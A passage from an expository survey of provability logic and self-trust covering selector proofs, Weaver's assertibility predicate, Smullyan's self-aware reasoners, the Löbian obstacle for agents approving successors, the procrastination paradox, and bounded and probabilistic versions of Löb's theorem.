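Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, defends this use of "prove" by pointing to textbooks. Complete induction is the principle that if each number has a property whenever all smaller numbers do, then every number has it. Textbooks prove it for a given formula by applying ordinary induction to "every number below x satisfies the formula". No single sentence of PA states the principle for all formulas, so the textbook proof is a method that gives a separate proof for each formula. Artemov argues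 that anyone who says PA proves complete induction has already accepted selector proofs and should accept them for consistency too.

PA has no single sentence that states complete induction for all formulas, so a method is the most we can ask for there. For consistency, PA does have a single sentence that covers all the statements N(x), namely Con(PA), but it cannot prove that sentence. Artemov replies that Con(PA) is too strong, because its "every x" also covers nonstandard numbers, which code no actual derivation. But the quantifier in every universal sentence of arithmetic also covers nonstandard numbers, and we still expect a proof of Goldbach's conjecture to prove the universal sentence.

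The earlier point about selector proofs of another system's consistency holds more generally, as *Properties of Selector Proofs* shows. Let F(x) be a property that a finite computation can check. PA has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when it proves

Con(PA) → for every x, F(x).

The selector follows from this implication by the same two cases as for N(x). A selector proof of Goldbach's conjecture would therefore amount to proving the conjecture from the assumption that PA is consistent. For PA's own consistency, the implication is trivial.

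Artemov answers such objections by pointing to the informal proof he requires behind the selector. That proof would contain a mistake if PA were inconsistent, and the formalization shows only that the proof uses nothing beyond PA. He adds that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem also needs an informal judgement, because we have to decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Rosser's sentence does not.

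This comparison is fair but incomplete, because the informal proof has to do more than select a formula. For each derivation x, the selector gives a proof in PA of N(x). To conclude that no derivation ends in 0 = 1, we still have to pass from "s(x) codes a proof of N(x)" to N(x). PA can make this step for each particular x, because a specific numeral names the proof. It cannot prove the step for all x at once, because it would then prove Con(PA). Grobner also says that selector proofs give no general way to pass from provability to truth.

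Artemov's account of what Gödel's theorem forbids fits this diagnosis. He calls a selector proof compact if all the proofs it produces use axioms from one finite part of PA. PA can prove that part sound, so a compact selector proof would yield a proof of Con(PA) in PA, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Artemov's selector is not compact, because longer derivations can contain more complicated formulas and so require more induction axioms.

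Artemov's simplest example of a selector proof that isn't compact answers a question from the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. The first stage is PA, the second adds Con(PA), each later stage adds the consistency of the one before it, and PAω combines all the stages. Any derivation in PAω uses axioms from some finite stage, and the consistency of that stage is an axiom of the next, so the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. Artemov accepts this as a proof in PAω that PAω is consistent, although PAω does not prove the single sentence Con(PAω).

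He also concludes that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to artificial intelligence that verifies itself. But for any derivation the program already has, the selector supplies a proof that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1, which the program could learn by reading the last line.

### Weaver's assertibility predicate

The self-verifying system in Weaver's 2013 paper adds a symbol △ to a system S that contains PA. The symbol means "assertible" and can apply to any sentence, including those that contain △. The resulting system, S△, keeps classical logic for sentences of arithmetic but uses intuitionistic logic for sentences with △. Its axioms for △ are as follows.

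- "A and B" is assertible exactly when A and B both are, and "A or B" exactly when at least one of them is.
- "Every n satisfies A(n)" is assertible exactly when A(n) is assertible for every n.
- If A(n) is assertible for some n, then "some n satisfies A(n)" is assertible.
- If A → B and A are assertible, so is B.
- A → △A, the capture principle.

One more axiom, which Weaver calls the jump axiom, states that all the other axioms of S△ are assertible. In Weaver's slides, a version without the axioms for "or" and "some" gives the same main results.

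S△ proves in a single sentence that all its theorems are assertible. The proof follows a derivation line by line.

1. The jump axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible.
2. The jump axiom is itself an axiom, so capture makes it assertible too.
3. Modus ponens leads from assertible sentences to assertible sentences, by the axiom for A → B. (The version of modus ponens for formulas with variables also needs the axiom for "every".)
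4. By induction on the number of lines, every line of every derivation is assertible.

The corresponding argument for truth fails in PA, because PA has no truth predicate that covers all its sentences. In S△, the predicate △ covers every sentence, and induction applies to formulas that contain it. Tarski's argument doesn't make S△ inconsistent, because a truth predicate would also need the step from △A back to A, which △ lacks.

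S△ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Let N(g) now mean that g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S△. By the earlier two-case argument, S△ proves that for every g, N(g) is provable in S△. Since every theorem is assertible, N(g) is assertible for every g. By the axiom for "every", the sentence "for every g, N(g)", which is Con(S△), is then assertible too. S cannot make this last step, from all instances to the general statement, for □.

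S△ proves △Con(S△) but, by Gödel's second theorem, does not prove Con(S△) if it is consistent. A release rule would therefore give S△ a new theorem, Con(S△), whereas the elimination rule for □ adds no theorems to a Σ1-sound system.

#### Why the system is consistent

Weaver proves that if S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, then S△ proves none of the sentences A, △A, △△A and so on. The proof rejects sentences in stages. Stage 0 rejects false equations but no sentence of the form △A, and each later stage rejects △A if the stage before it rejected A. A stage rejects "A and B" if it rejects either part, and similar rules cover "or", "every" and "some". A stage rejects A → B if, at that stage or an earlier one, B is rejected and A is not.

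Weaver checks that no stage rejects an axiom. No stage rejects capture, for example, because a stage that rejects △A has also rejected A. Modus ponens never leads from unrejected sentences to a rejected one, because if some stage rejected B but no stage rejected A, that stage would also reject A → B. So no stage rejects a theorem. But stage 0 rejects every false sentence A of arithmetic, stage 1 rejects △A, stage 2 rejects △△A, and so on, so none of these sentences is a theorem.

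Stage 0 also rejects "0 = 1 is not assertible". This sentence abbreviates △⊥ → ⊥, and stage 0 rejects ⊥ but not △⊥. So S△ proves neither that 0 = 1 is assertible nor that it is not. If we allowed excluded middle for sentences containing △, the system would prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

If we assume only that S is consistent, S△ is consistent too, because any model of S satisfies the axioms for △ when we let △ apply to every sentence. S△ therefore proves no sentences of arithmetic that S doesn't already prove. The axioms also allow a reading on which "assertible" applies to 0 = 1, and on that reading "every theorem is assertible" is trivially true. If S is PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA), S△ even proves △⊥.

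Whittle answers a similar objection to his predicate Pr by noting that no theory forces its intended interpretation. This reply also supports Weaver's reading of △ as "assertible", but the formal theorem then gives a reason to trust S△ only to someone who already accepts S and, on that reading, the axioms for △. Such a person may well infer Con(S△) from △Con(S△), but they make that inference outside the system.

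The table compares what each approach changes and how far it leads towards A. It assumes that S is sound.

| Approach | What changes | What the system proves about itself | Passing from the endorsement to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosser's predicate | a proof counts only if no proof of the opposite has a smaller code | ¬□ᴿ⊥ | the rule adds no theorems; the implication is unprovable for some A |
| Feferman's predicate | a proof counts only if it uses a consistent initial part of the axioms | ¬□ᶠ⊥ | the same as for Rosser's predicate |
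| Willard's arithmetics | no axiom that products always exist, and tableaux instead of ordinary proofs; or ordinary proofs, but no axiom that successors always exist | no proof of the chosen kind ends in 0 = 1 (an axiom) | the implication is unprovable for some A |
| Artemov's named proofs | the endorsement names a particular proof t | t:A → A, for each t and A | possible, but only with t in hand |
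| Artemov's selector proofs | a list of statements replaces Con(S) | for every x, s(x) codes a proof of N(x) | possible for each x, but not for all x in one proof |
| Weaver's S△ | a new predicate △, with intuitionistic logic for sentences that contain it | every theorem is assertible, and so is Con(S△) | no release rule; adding one would give new theorems |

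## An agent that relies on its own later proofs

Löb's theorem holds for any notion that satisfies D1 to D3 and the diagonal lemma, and belief may be such a notion. Raymond Smullyan explored this in *Logicians Who Reason about Themselves* (1986). *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) quotes his remark that there is "a complete parallelism" between logicians who believe propositions and mathematical systems that prove them. The parallel matters for an agent that acts on what it proves, because it must decide whether to rely on proofs it has not yet found.

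### Reasoners who have beliefs about their beliefs

Suppose a reasoner meets the three conditions, where □A means "she believes A". Whenever she believes A, she also believes that she believes it. She believes that her beliefs are closed under modus ponens, and that if she believes A, then she believes that she believes it.

Smullyan replaced the diagonal lemma with an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A native tells the reasoner, "You will never believe that I am a knight." He is a knight exactly when she never believes that he is one, so "he is a knight" corresponds to Gödel's sentence. If she also believes that her beliefs are consistent, she can reason like this:

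1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he told me, so I will believe that I don't believe he is a knight.
2. I will also believe that I do believe it, so my beliefs will be inconsistent.
3. But my beliefs are consistent, so I will never believe that he is a knight.
4. That is what he told me, so he is a knight.

She now believes that he is a knight, and by steps 1 and 2 her beliefs are inconsistent. This argument is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applied to beliefs.

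A similar story illustrates Löb's theorem. A patient believes that a cure will work if she believes it will. A native tells her, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, the cure will work." She reasons that if she came to believe he is a knight, she would believe his statement and also believe that she believes he is a knight. She would then believe that the cure will work, so it would work. His statement is therefore true, and he is a knight. Since she now believes he is a knight, she concludes that the cure will work, although her only evidence about the cure is that believing in it is enough.

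According to Ahrenbach, Smullyan called a reasoner modest if she trusts only particular beliefs that she has good reasons for, not her beliefs in general. By Löb's theorem, a reasoner who meets the three conditions can believe "if I believe A, then A" only when she already believes A.

### Believing that one's beliefs are consistent

Nobody believes all the consequences of her beliefs, so the three conditions do not describe a real person. Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, therefore applies them to what follows from a person's beliefs. Let B* be the set of sentences that follow in PA from sentences she believes, and let BC(A) be the statement that A is in B*. If a machine could list her beliefs and B* is consistent, BC satisfies D1 to D3. By Gödel's second theorem, B* then does not contain ¬BC(⊥), the statement that 0 = 1 does not follow from her beliefs, so she doesn't believe that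 statement.

If no machine could list her beliefs, D3 needs another justification. Schwarz suggests positive introspection, the principle that whenever she believes something, she believes that she believes it. Suppose A follows from her beliefs A₁, …, Aₙ. By positive introspection, she also believes that she believes each of these. PA proves that A follows from A₁, …, Aₙ, so it follows from her beliefs that A follows from her beliefs. Löb's argument also requires D3 itself to be in B*, so she has to accept the principle as well as satisfy it. Schwarz concludes that people who are aware of what they believe cannot consistently believe that their beliefs are consistent.

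A reader of his post found a gap in this argument. ¬BC(⊥) is a sentence in the language of arithmetic with a belief predicate, whereas "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" is a claim about a person. Someone whose only mathematical belief is 0 = 0 can believe the claim about themselves without believing the formal sentence. The reader added that if a person has finitely many mathematical beliefs, the obvious arithmetical formula for "is one of my beliefs" lists the codes of those beliefs. A sentence containing this list normally has a larger code than any number on it, so the sentence is not one of the listed beliefs.

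In April 2026 Schwarz accepted that there was a gap, though he still found it odd that ¬BC(⊥) cannot even follow from her beliefs. The argument therefore limits B* but does not yet show that a person cannot consistently believe that her beliefs are consistent.

Knowledge leads to a paradox more directly, because what a person knows must be true. Write K(A) for "I know A", and let G be a sentence for which PA proves G ↔ ¬K(G). Since K(G) implies G, the assertible liar argument works with "known" in place of "assertible" and proves both ¬K(G) and G. I have proved G from premises I seem to know, so I should know G. But the same premises imply that I don't. Schwarz thinks the easiest way out is to deny that I can come to know G by going through its proof, though he finds this hard to accept.

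### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers, computer scientists and game theorists use modal logics to describe ideal reasoners. Ahrenbach argues that the most common of these fail when the reasoners can consider sentences about their own knowledge or belief.

In S5, a logic of knowledge, whatever is known is true, and anyone who does not know A knows that she does not know it. These principles imply positive introspection, KA → KKA. S5 also includes the counterparts of D1 and D2, so Löb's theorem follows once we allow self-referring sentences. The theorem says that if KA → A is provable, so is A. S5 proves KA → A for every A, so the reasoner knows every sentence, including 0 = 1. Jaakko Hintikka's logic S4 drops the principle about not knowing but takes positive introspection as an axiom, so its reasoner also knows every sentence once we allow self-referring ones.

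KD45, the usual logic of belief, allows false beliefs but not inconsistent ones, so it has the theorem ¬B⊥. This is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥, which the reasoner believes because she believes all theorems. By Löb's theorem she then believes ⊥, which contradicts ¬B⊥. Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann's combined logic of knowledge and belief fails for both knowledge and belief.

A defender could exclude self-referring sentences from the language. Ahrenbach replies that people understand such sentences, and that game theorists already use one to define common knowledge: A is common knowledge if A is true and everyone knows that A is common knowledge. But this definition never negates a claim about knowledge, so a defender could allow sentences like it and still exclude G ↔ ¬KG.

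Ahrenbach's two replacement logics drop positive introspection for both knowledge and belief. They keep the principles that known sentences are true and that beliefs are consistent, but leave out the principles about not knowing and not believing, since these would bring positive introspection back. In one logic, a person who believes A does not believe that she doesn't know A. The other requires only that she does not know that she doesn't know A. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger requirement that anyone who believes A believes that she knows it, because this would restore positive introspection for belief.

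These changes block the usual proof of Löb's theorem, but not the paradox about knowledge. Both logics keep the truth principle KA → A and the rule that every theorem is known. If we add a sentence G with G ↔ ¬KG, the truth principle proves G and the rule then gives KG, which contradicts ¬KG. This argument does not use positive introspection, so to handle G the logics would also have to weaken the truth principle or the rule about theorems. The treatment of belief is more promising, and resembles Feferman's predicate, which also gives up D3.

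### The Löbian obstacle

For an agent that acts, the problem is whether it can approve decisions that it or another agent will make later. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which may approve further ones, like repeating tiles. The paper came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit. Its agents reason in a formal system and act only on proofs.

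Suppose an agent controls a reactor, and its goal G is that the temperature stays below a limit until noon tomorrow. It takes an action only after proving in S that the action leads to G. It now considers building a successor that follows the same rule but can process more sensor data. Before building the successor, the agent must prove in S that doing so leads to G.

1. The agent reads the successor's program and proves that it will take some action b.
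2. It also proves that the successor takes an action only if S proves that the action leads to G. So it knows □(b → G), but it does not know which action b will be.
3. To conclude that G will hold, the agent needs b → G.
4. To get this from □(b → G), it needs the soundness implication □(b → G) → (b → G).
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves this implication for a given b only if it already proves b → G.

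This is the Löbian obstacle. The agent can avoid it by working out which action the successor will take and proving that this action leads to G, but then it hardly needs the successor. The agent wants a successor with more data because it cannot work out tomorrow's best valve settings itself, so it has to approve the successor's choices without knowing what they are.

Even if the agent knows that its successor will apply S without mistakes, it still cannot prove in S that everything S proves is true.

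### Acting on a proof that one does not have

Before considering successors that act for themselves, Weaver examines simpler cases in which the agent itself acts once it has established a sentence A. For example, A might be the sentence "this valve setting is safe", and the agent is allowed to use that setting once it has proved A.

In one case, the agent builds an assistant that searches for proofs in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The agent knows that the assistant reasons correctly in S, so it concludes □A. But it may act only on A, so it has to obtain the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the proof will pass.

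In another case, the agent itself proves that a proof of A exists. It may even have a program that would write the proof, but the program would take far too long to run. The sentence L is an extreme example. Its shortest proof has more than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, although □L has a short proof.

The designers can solve both problems by letting □A permit every action that A permits. The agent can then act on the assistant's report or on its own short proof of □A. This is the elimination rule applied to actions, so it is safe if S is Σ1-sound. The designers need to know that S is Σ1-sound, but the agent does not have to prove it.

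This rule does not cover every case in which the agent ought to be able to act. Suppose the agent proves "A or □A", and the truth of either A or □A would permit it to act. The agent may still be unable to prove either one separately. Weaver credits this case to Cameron Freer. Gödel's sentence G is an example. Since S proves G ↔ ¬□G, it also proves "G or □G". Yet if S is Σ1-sound, it does not prove G, □G, □□G or any sentence with more boxes in front of G. So if G permits an action, the agent has proved that one of two sufficient conditions holds, but the rule does not let it act.

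Ignoring □ altogether when deciding what permits an action would go too far. PA proves Gödel's second theorem, that if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1. Deleting "PA proves" from both halves of this conditional gives "if Con(PA), then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to ¬Con(PA).

Weaver's solution uses his system S△ and lets an agent that has proved △A take any action that a proof of A would allow. S△ proves that all its theorems are assertible, so it proves □A → △A, where □ now means provability in S△. Suppose the agent has proved "A or □A". A implies △A by capture, and □A also implies △A, so the agent can infer △A and may act. The same rule covers an agent that has proved "for every n, □A(n)" but needs "for every n, A(n)".

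The agent never infers A from △A. Its designers moved this step from the logic to the rule for acting, so it no longer affects consistency, but its safety still depends on S. For example, if S is PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA), then S△ proves △⊥ and therefore △A for every A, so the rule allows the agent to do anything.

### When the successor may act

In all of these cases, the agent decides whether a particular sentence permits a particular action. To hand decisions over to a successor, it has to approve in advance every judgement the successor might make. Weaver notes that the designers can avoid this by letting the successor prove theorems but not act, which makes it an assistant. The rule about △A is then enough. In an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean protecting the part of the program that controls actions from being rewritten.

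If the successor must act, it could use a weaker system than its parent, so that the agents move down the earlier sequence from S₃ to S₂, S₁ and finally S. The agent using S cannot approve any successor of this kind. Starting at one of Turing's infinite ordinals only delays this, because every descent through the ordinals ends after finitely many steps. An agent at level ω can choose a successor at level one million, for example, but at most one million more can follow.

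Weaver reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give two constructions in which the sequence of agents never ends and no agent's system falls below a chosen strength. He calls them clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor". A sequence of systems Tₙ illustrates how this is possible. Let k be the smallest code of a proof of 0 = 1 in the set theory ZFC, if there is one. Let Con₀ be a trivial truth, and let each Conⱼ₊₁ state that PA plus Conⱼ is consistent. Then let Tₙ be PA plus the axiom "if k exists and is at least n, then Conₖ₋ₙ holds".

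Each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The proof starts by checking that no number up to n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, and then splits into two cases.

- If k exists, the axiom of Tₙ gives Conₖ₋ₙ, which states that PA with Conₖ₋ₙ₋₁ is consistent. In this case that system has the same theorems as Tₙ₊₁.
- If k does not exist, ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves all the axioms of Tₙ₊₁, so Tₙ₊₁ is consistent too.

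Every Tₙ contains PA, so none is weaker than PA. If such a theory is consistent, its proofs of universal sentences, the kind of sentence Goldbach's conjecture is, can be trusted. An agent using Tₙ could therefore approve a successor using Tₙ₊₁ as long as they act only on universal sentences. But if ZFC is consistent, k does not exist and the added axioms have no effect. The agent's argument for trusting its successor allows for a contradiction in set theory that we believe does not exist, and this seems a strange basis for trusting a system such as a reactor controller.

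Weaver's own construction has a similar oddity. He adds infinitely many constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, with axioms stating that each is one larger than the next. No sequence of natural numbers can decrease forever, but any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, so adding them does not make the system inconsistent. The first agent acts if it proves that its action leads to G preceded by κ₁ copies of △, and the second needs a proof with κ₂ copies.

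Suppose the second agent takes an action for which it has such a proof. S△ proves that every theorem is assertible, so "this action leads to G with κ₂ copies of △" is assertible. By capture, it is also assertible that the second agent takes the action. Together these give G with κ₂ + 1 copies of △. Since κ₂ + 1 = κ₁, the first agent may activate the second. The second agent can approve a third in the same way. All the agents use the same system, and none of the constants has a definite value that could fall to zero as agents are added. Weaver doubted that the problem has any standard solution as it stands.

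### Parametric polymorphism

The 2013 paper's main way around the obstacle is parametric polymorphism, a programming term for writing one procedure that works for data of every type. Here the agent writes one proof that works for every level of trust, so it never has to choose a level that its successors would use up.

One version extends S to a system Sκ by adding a constant κ, which stands for a number that the agent does not know. For each formula A(κ), Sκ has the axiom that if κ > 0 and Sκ proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1) is true.

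These axioms refer to proofs that use the axioms themselves, just like the axioms of the inconsistent system S*. But if S is sound, all the theorems of Sκ are true whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the new axioms are true because they apply only when κ is greater than 0. If all the theorems are true when κ is n, the axioms are also true when κ is n + 1, because they then require only that the theorems be true for n.

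Now suppose the reactor agent requires a proof in Sκ that its action keeps the temperature below the limit for the next κ minutes. It considers building a successor that will take over after one minute and follow the same rule. It also proves that the successor will take some action. It can then reason in Sκ:

1. If κ = 0, there are no minutes to consider.
2. If κ > 0, the successor acts only if Sκ proves that its action keeps the temperature below the limit for κ minutes.
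3. By the axiom, that action keeps the temperature below the limit for κ − 1 minutes.
4. If the agent can show that the first minute is safe too, the temperature stays below the limit for κ minutes in all.

The successor can use the same system to approve another successor in the same way. From outside, we can see that the argument holds for every value of κ, so the temperature stays below the limit as long as the agents follow the rule. The agents cannot draw this conclusion themselves, because they prove that they are safe for κ minutes but do not know whether κ is 10 or 0.

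Sκ also gives only conditional trust in statements that do not mention κ. An agent that receives a report that Sκ proves A can conclude only that if κ > 0, then A. It cannot remove this condition, because Sκ does not prove κ > 0. Suppose one assistant reports A and a second accepts A because of that report. The second assistant has proved only "if κ > 0, then A", and anyone who relies on the second assistant gets only "if κ > 1, then A". Mathematical results passed along in this way still lose the strength that the method was meant to preserve, because the condition on κ becomes stricter.

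Later work went beyond a single example of such agents. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) reports that he and Benja Fallenstein had shown that some proof-based agents can approve similar successors if the agents can prove certain basic facts about their environment. He then shows that they can prove these facts in causal graphs with a particular structure.

### The procrastination paradox

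Too much trust in successors causes a different failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in a technical note, *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013). An agent has to make sure that someone presses a button at some time, no matter when. At each step, it looks for a proof that someone will press the button later. If it finds one, it waits. Otherwise, it presses the button.

Suppose the agent's system includes the claim that everything it proves is true. At step 1, the agent reasons that at step 2 it will either press the button or find a proof that someone will press it later. In the second case, someone will press it later, because everything the system proves is true. Either way, someone will press the button after step 1, so the agent waits. At step 2, it reasons the same way about step 3 and waits again. It never presses the button, although at every step it has a proof that someone will.

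Such a system is inconsistent, like S*, so it proves false statements. But the argument also works if each step has its own system, which asserts the soundness of the next system but not its own. Each agent in the sequence can prove that the next one will either press the button or have a correct proof that someone will press it later. So every agent waits, and all the proofs have a false conclusion. The systems in an endless sequence therefore cannot all be sound if each one asserts the full soundness of the next.

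The sequence Tₙ avoids this problem because each system proves only that the next one is consistent. Consistency justifies trusting the next system's proofs of universal sentences, but "someone will press the button" is not a universal sentence.

Parametric polymorphism avoids it too, but the method suits goals of preventing an event better than goals of bringing one about. Suppose the agent waits only if Sκ proves that someone will press the button within the next κ steps. If κ = 0, this claim is false because there are no steps in which to press the button. The theorems of Sκ are true for every value of κ, so Sκ does not prove the claim, and the agent presses the button at once. For the reactor, the case κ = 0 was harmless because nothing can go wrong in zero minutes.

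An agent could extend the deadline to 10 + κ steps, but the case κ = 0 would then require a proof, without using the new axioms, that someone will press the button within ten steps. So an agent that cannot finish a task itself cannot use this method to hand the task to a more capable successor, even if the successor would certainly succeed.

### Whether trust has to be a theorem

Some critics think the obstacle comes from requiring the agent to prove that S is sound. An agent that acts on proofs in S already relies on S being sound, whether or not it can prove this. A chess program similarly relies on its code having the correct rules of chess, without containing a statement that the rules are correct. The critics argue that if the agent acts on its own proofs without first proving S sound, it can treat another agent's proofs in S the same way. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, since the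 agent's trust in S does not have to be a theorem of S.

This objection is right about an assistant's report. Letting □A permit whatever A permits puts the trust in the agent's program rather than in S, and the rule is safe if S is Σ1-sound. But the objection doesn't cover the agent's decision whether to build a successor, because the agent's own rule requires a proof that building it leads to G. If the agent's trust in S does not appear in the proof, the proof still lacks the step from □(b → G) to b → G. If the designers add that trust as axioms, the agent uses S₁. It can then approve a successor that acts on proofs in S, but not one that also acts on proofs in S₁.

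The critics can answer that both agents may believe S is sound but accept only proofs in S from each other. This works for exchanging theorems, but whether a parent can approve a successor depends on which proofs the parent acts on. If it acts only on proofs in S, it cannot approve a successor that does the same. If it also acts on proofs in S₁, it can approve that successor, but the successor's rule is stricter than its own, so the descending sequence starts again. The objection does show that the designers may have good reason to trust both agents, but to use that reason they have to change the agent's rule for acting.

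One possible change is to let the agent build any successor that provably follows the same rule. Without assuming its own soundness, S can often prove that a new program acts only when a proof in S exists, just as each new proof checker in Milawa is verified against an earlier one. But the agent then approves the successor because of how it makes decisions, without proving that building it will lead to G. The agent might use half of the reactor's backup power to build a successor that follows the rule perfectly but has too little power left to control the temperature. To avoid this, the agent would have to compare the likely results of building the successor with those of acting itself, which again requires judging decisions that the successor has not yet made.

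### A top level that never changes

Designers could also keep the highest level of the agent's reasoning fixed, meaning the small program that checks proofs and permits actions. The agent could still improve its models of the world and its methods for finding proofs. No new program would replace the fixed one, so it might seem that the agent never has to approve a successor's judgement.

This removes the question of whether to replace the program, but the agent still has to make decisions later. Suppose the reactor agent can spend an hour recalibrating a sensor before it chooses the valve settings. To prove that recalibrating leads to G, it has to prove that the settings it chooses afterwards will lead to G. It doesn't yet know which settings it will choose, only that it will have a proof in S that they lead to G. So it needs the same soundness implication as before, even though its program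 hasn't changed.

A fixed top level makes the problem easier if the agent needs no proof about its later decisions. The agent could check each action as it is proposed, and the designers could accept that it will sometimes choose a worse plan because it cannot rely on its later choices. This seems a reasonable compromise for an agent with limited tasks. It is harder to apply to a system that learns its methods, because designers who do not know in detail what it has learned would also have to make sure that no part of it builds other agents or bypasses the fixed program.

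The remaining choice is to stop requiring proofs that actions will succeed. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but that he did not show that such agents would approve similar successors. The paper sketches results of this kind for agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility.

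## Self-trust by probability, bounded proof or testing

Löb's theorem is about a system that accepts only what it proves and sets no limit on the length of its proofs. A real agent has to stop searching for a proof at some point, and it can act on a claim that is only probable or has passed a test. Any of these differences might let the agent rely on its later reasoning without proving that S is sound.

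### Proofs of limited length

Let □[k]A mean that A has a proof in S with at most k characters. For any particular A and k, S proves □[k]A → A, even if A is false. S can check each of the finitely many strings of up to k characters, just as it checked a single named proof in Artemov's derivation.

But this check takes at least as long as the search that the agent wanted to avoid. The agent needs either a short proof of the implication or a single proof that covers every limit. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for the single proof. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose S proves

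for every k, □[f(k)]p(k) → p(k).

Then there is a number m such that S proves p(k) for every k above m.

If p(k) is the same sentence A for every k, the displayed statement is equivalent to □A → A, and the theorem becomes Löb's original one. When A is 0 = 1, the displayed statement is equivalent to Con(S). A consistent S cannot prove this, although it proves every instance of the displayed statement.

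The conditions on S are versions of D1 to D3 that track proof length. Combining proofs of A → B and A into a proof of B may add only a constant number of characters. If A has a proof of k characters, S must be able to prove this fact in at most E(k) characters, for some function E, and must also be able to prove □[k]A → □[E(k)]□[k]A. S must write numbers compactly, so that k takes about log k characters. The function f must then grow faster than E applied to any multiple of log k. Critch expects E(k) to grow only in proportion to k in a proof checker designed for easy verification, so f(k) = k is more than enough.

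The proof follows the eleven lines of the original with a length limit at each step. The sentence ψ(k) is now equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof with at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". The function g grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that a proof of g(k) characters and the record of checking it fit into f(k) characters. At line 9, S has one proof that ψ(k) holds for all large k. Substituting a particular k adds about log k characters, so for large k the resulting proof of ψ(k) is within the limit g(k). For small k the proof may exceed the limit, so the conclusion holds only for k above m.

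The same steps also work for a single length limit k. If S has a proof of □[k]A → A that is much shorter than k characters, and A is also short, the steps turn that proof into a proof of A that is only moderately longer. So Löb's theorem still constrains an agent that can write only short proofs. The agent cannot establish that a successor's long proof of A would be correct unless A also has a fairly short proof.

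The theorem also has a constructive use. Critch considers two programs that read each other's code before they play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program called FairBot searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

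Two FairBots with limit k cooperate when k is large enough, although each seems to wait for the other until the search runs out. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and none gave the right answer with a valid argument at first. To prove the result, let p(k) be "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". If p(k) has a proof within the limit, both programs find it and cooperate, so S proves □[k]p(k) → p(k) for every k. By the theorem, p(k) then holds for all large enough k.

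S can prove the implication here because the programs make it true by taking the predicted action when they find the proof. An agent cannot make "this valve setting is safe" true by finding a proof of it. The theorem can therefore help agents coordinate, but it does not help the reactor agent approve a successor's judgement about valves.

### Being 99 per cent sure of one's own reasoning

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* what a consistent agent may believe about its own reasoning if it is only 99% confident in that reasoning. His agent could save energy by replacing its deduction engine with a generator of random answers. It should keep the engine because the engine's answers are right, but the engine cannot prove that they are.

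A reader replied that the agent only has to work out that random answers would lead to bad decisions. Christiano answered with the example of a choice between two boxes. To justify keeping the engine for this choice, the agent needs the claim "if the engine concludes that box A is better, box A is better". This is a soundness implication, so if the engine proved it, the engine would also prove that box A is better, whatever the boxes contained.

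Christiano's weaker kind of trust concerns calibration. Suppose an agent considers the possibility that it will assign probability p to A at a certain time. If it believes it is perfectly calibrated, the probability that this happens and A is true must be exactly p times the probability that it happens. For p = 1, the agent is certain that A is true if it becomes certain of A, and Löb's argument seems to apply. Christiano proposed letting the factor be anywhere between p − 0.01 and p + 0.01, and asked whether this would still lead to a contradiction. Another reader pointed out that errors can be correlated. An agent that overrates one piece of evidence may overrate the next for the same reason, so a margin of 0.01 for each belief does not limit how many beliefs can be wrong at once.

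Uncertainty can block Löb's proof if "the agent believes A" means that the agent gives A a probability above 0.99. D2 then fails. If A → B and A both have probabilities above 0.99, we can conclude only that B has a probability above 0.98, because the two chances of error add up. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (Demski, 2023) gives the general rule that a threshold of c falls to 2c − 1. Line 7 of the eleven-line proof therefore shows only that A has a probability above 0.98. The proof stops there because the assumption "if I believe A, then A" needs a probability above 0.99.

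But it stops only if the agent, besides giving up certainty about A, is also slightly unsure of its own probabilities. The loss at line 7 comes from the chance that the agent is wrong about whether it believes ψ. If it could prove that whenever it believes ψ, it is certain that it believes ψ, nothing would be lost and A would follow. Now let A be 0 = 1. The laws of probability give 0 = 1 a probability of 0, so an agent that can prove those laws can prove "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". With no loss at line 7, it would then prove 0 = 1.

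### The reflection principle

In 2013 Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a consistent way to do this. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. They add a symbol P to the language for the system's own probabilities. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, states the principle that P should satisfy. For all rational numbers a and b,

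if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

For example, if the system assigns A probability 0.7, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that A's probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and to the same statement with the bounds 0.69999 and 0.70001. But the principle does not guarantee that it assigns probability 1 to the statement that A's probability is exactly 0.7.

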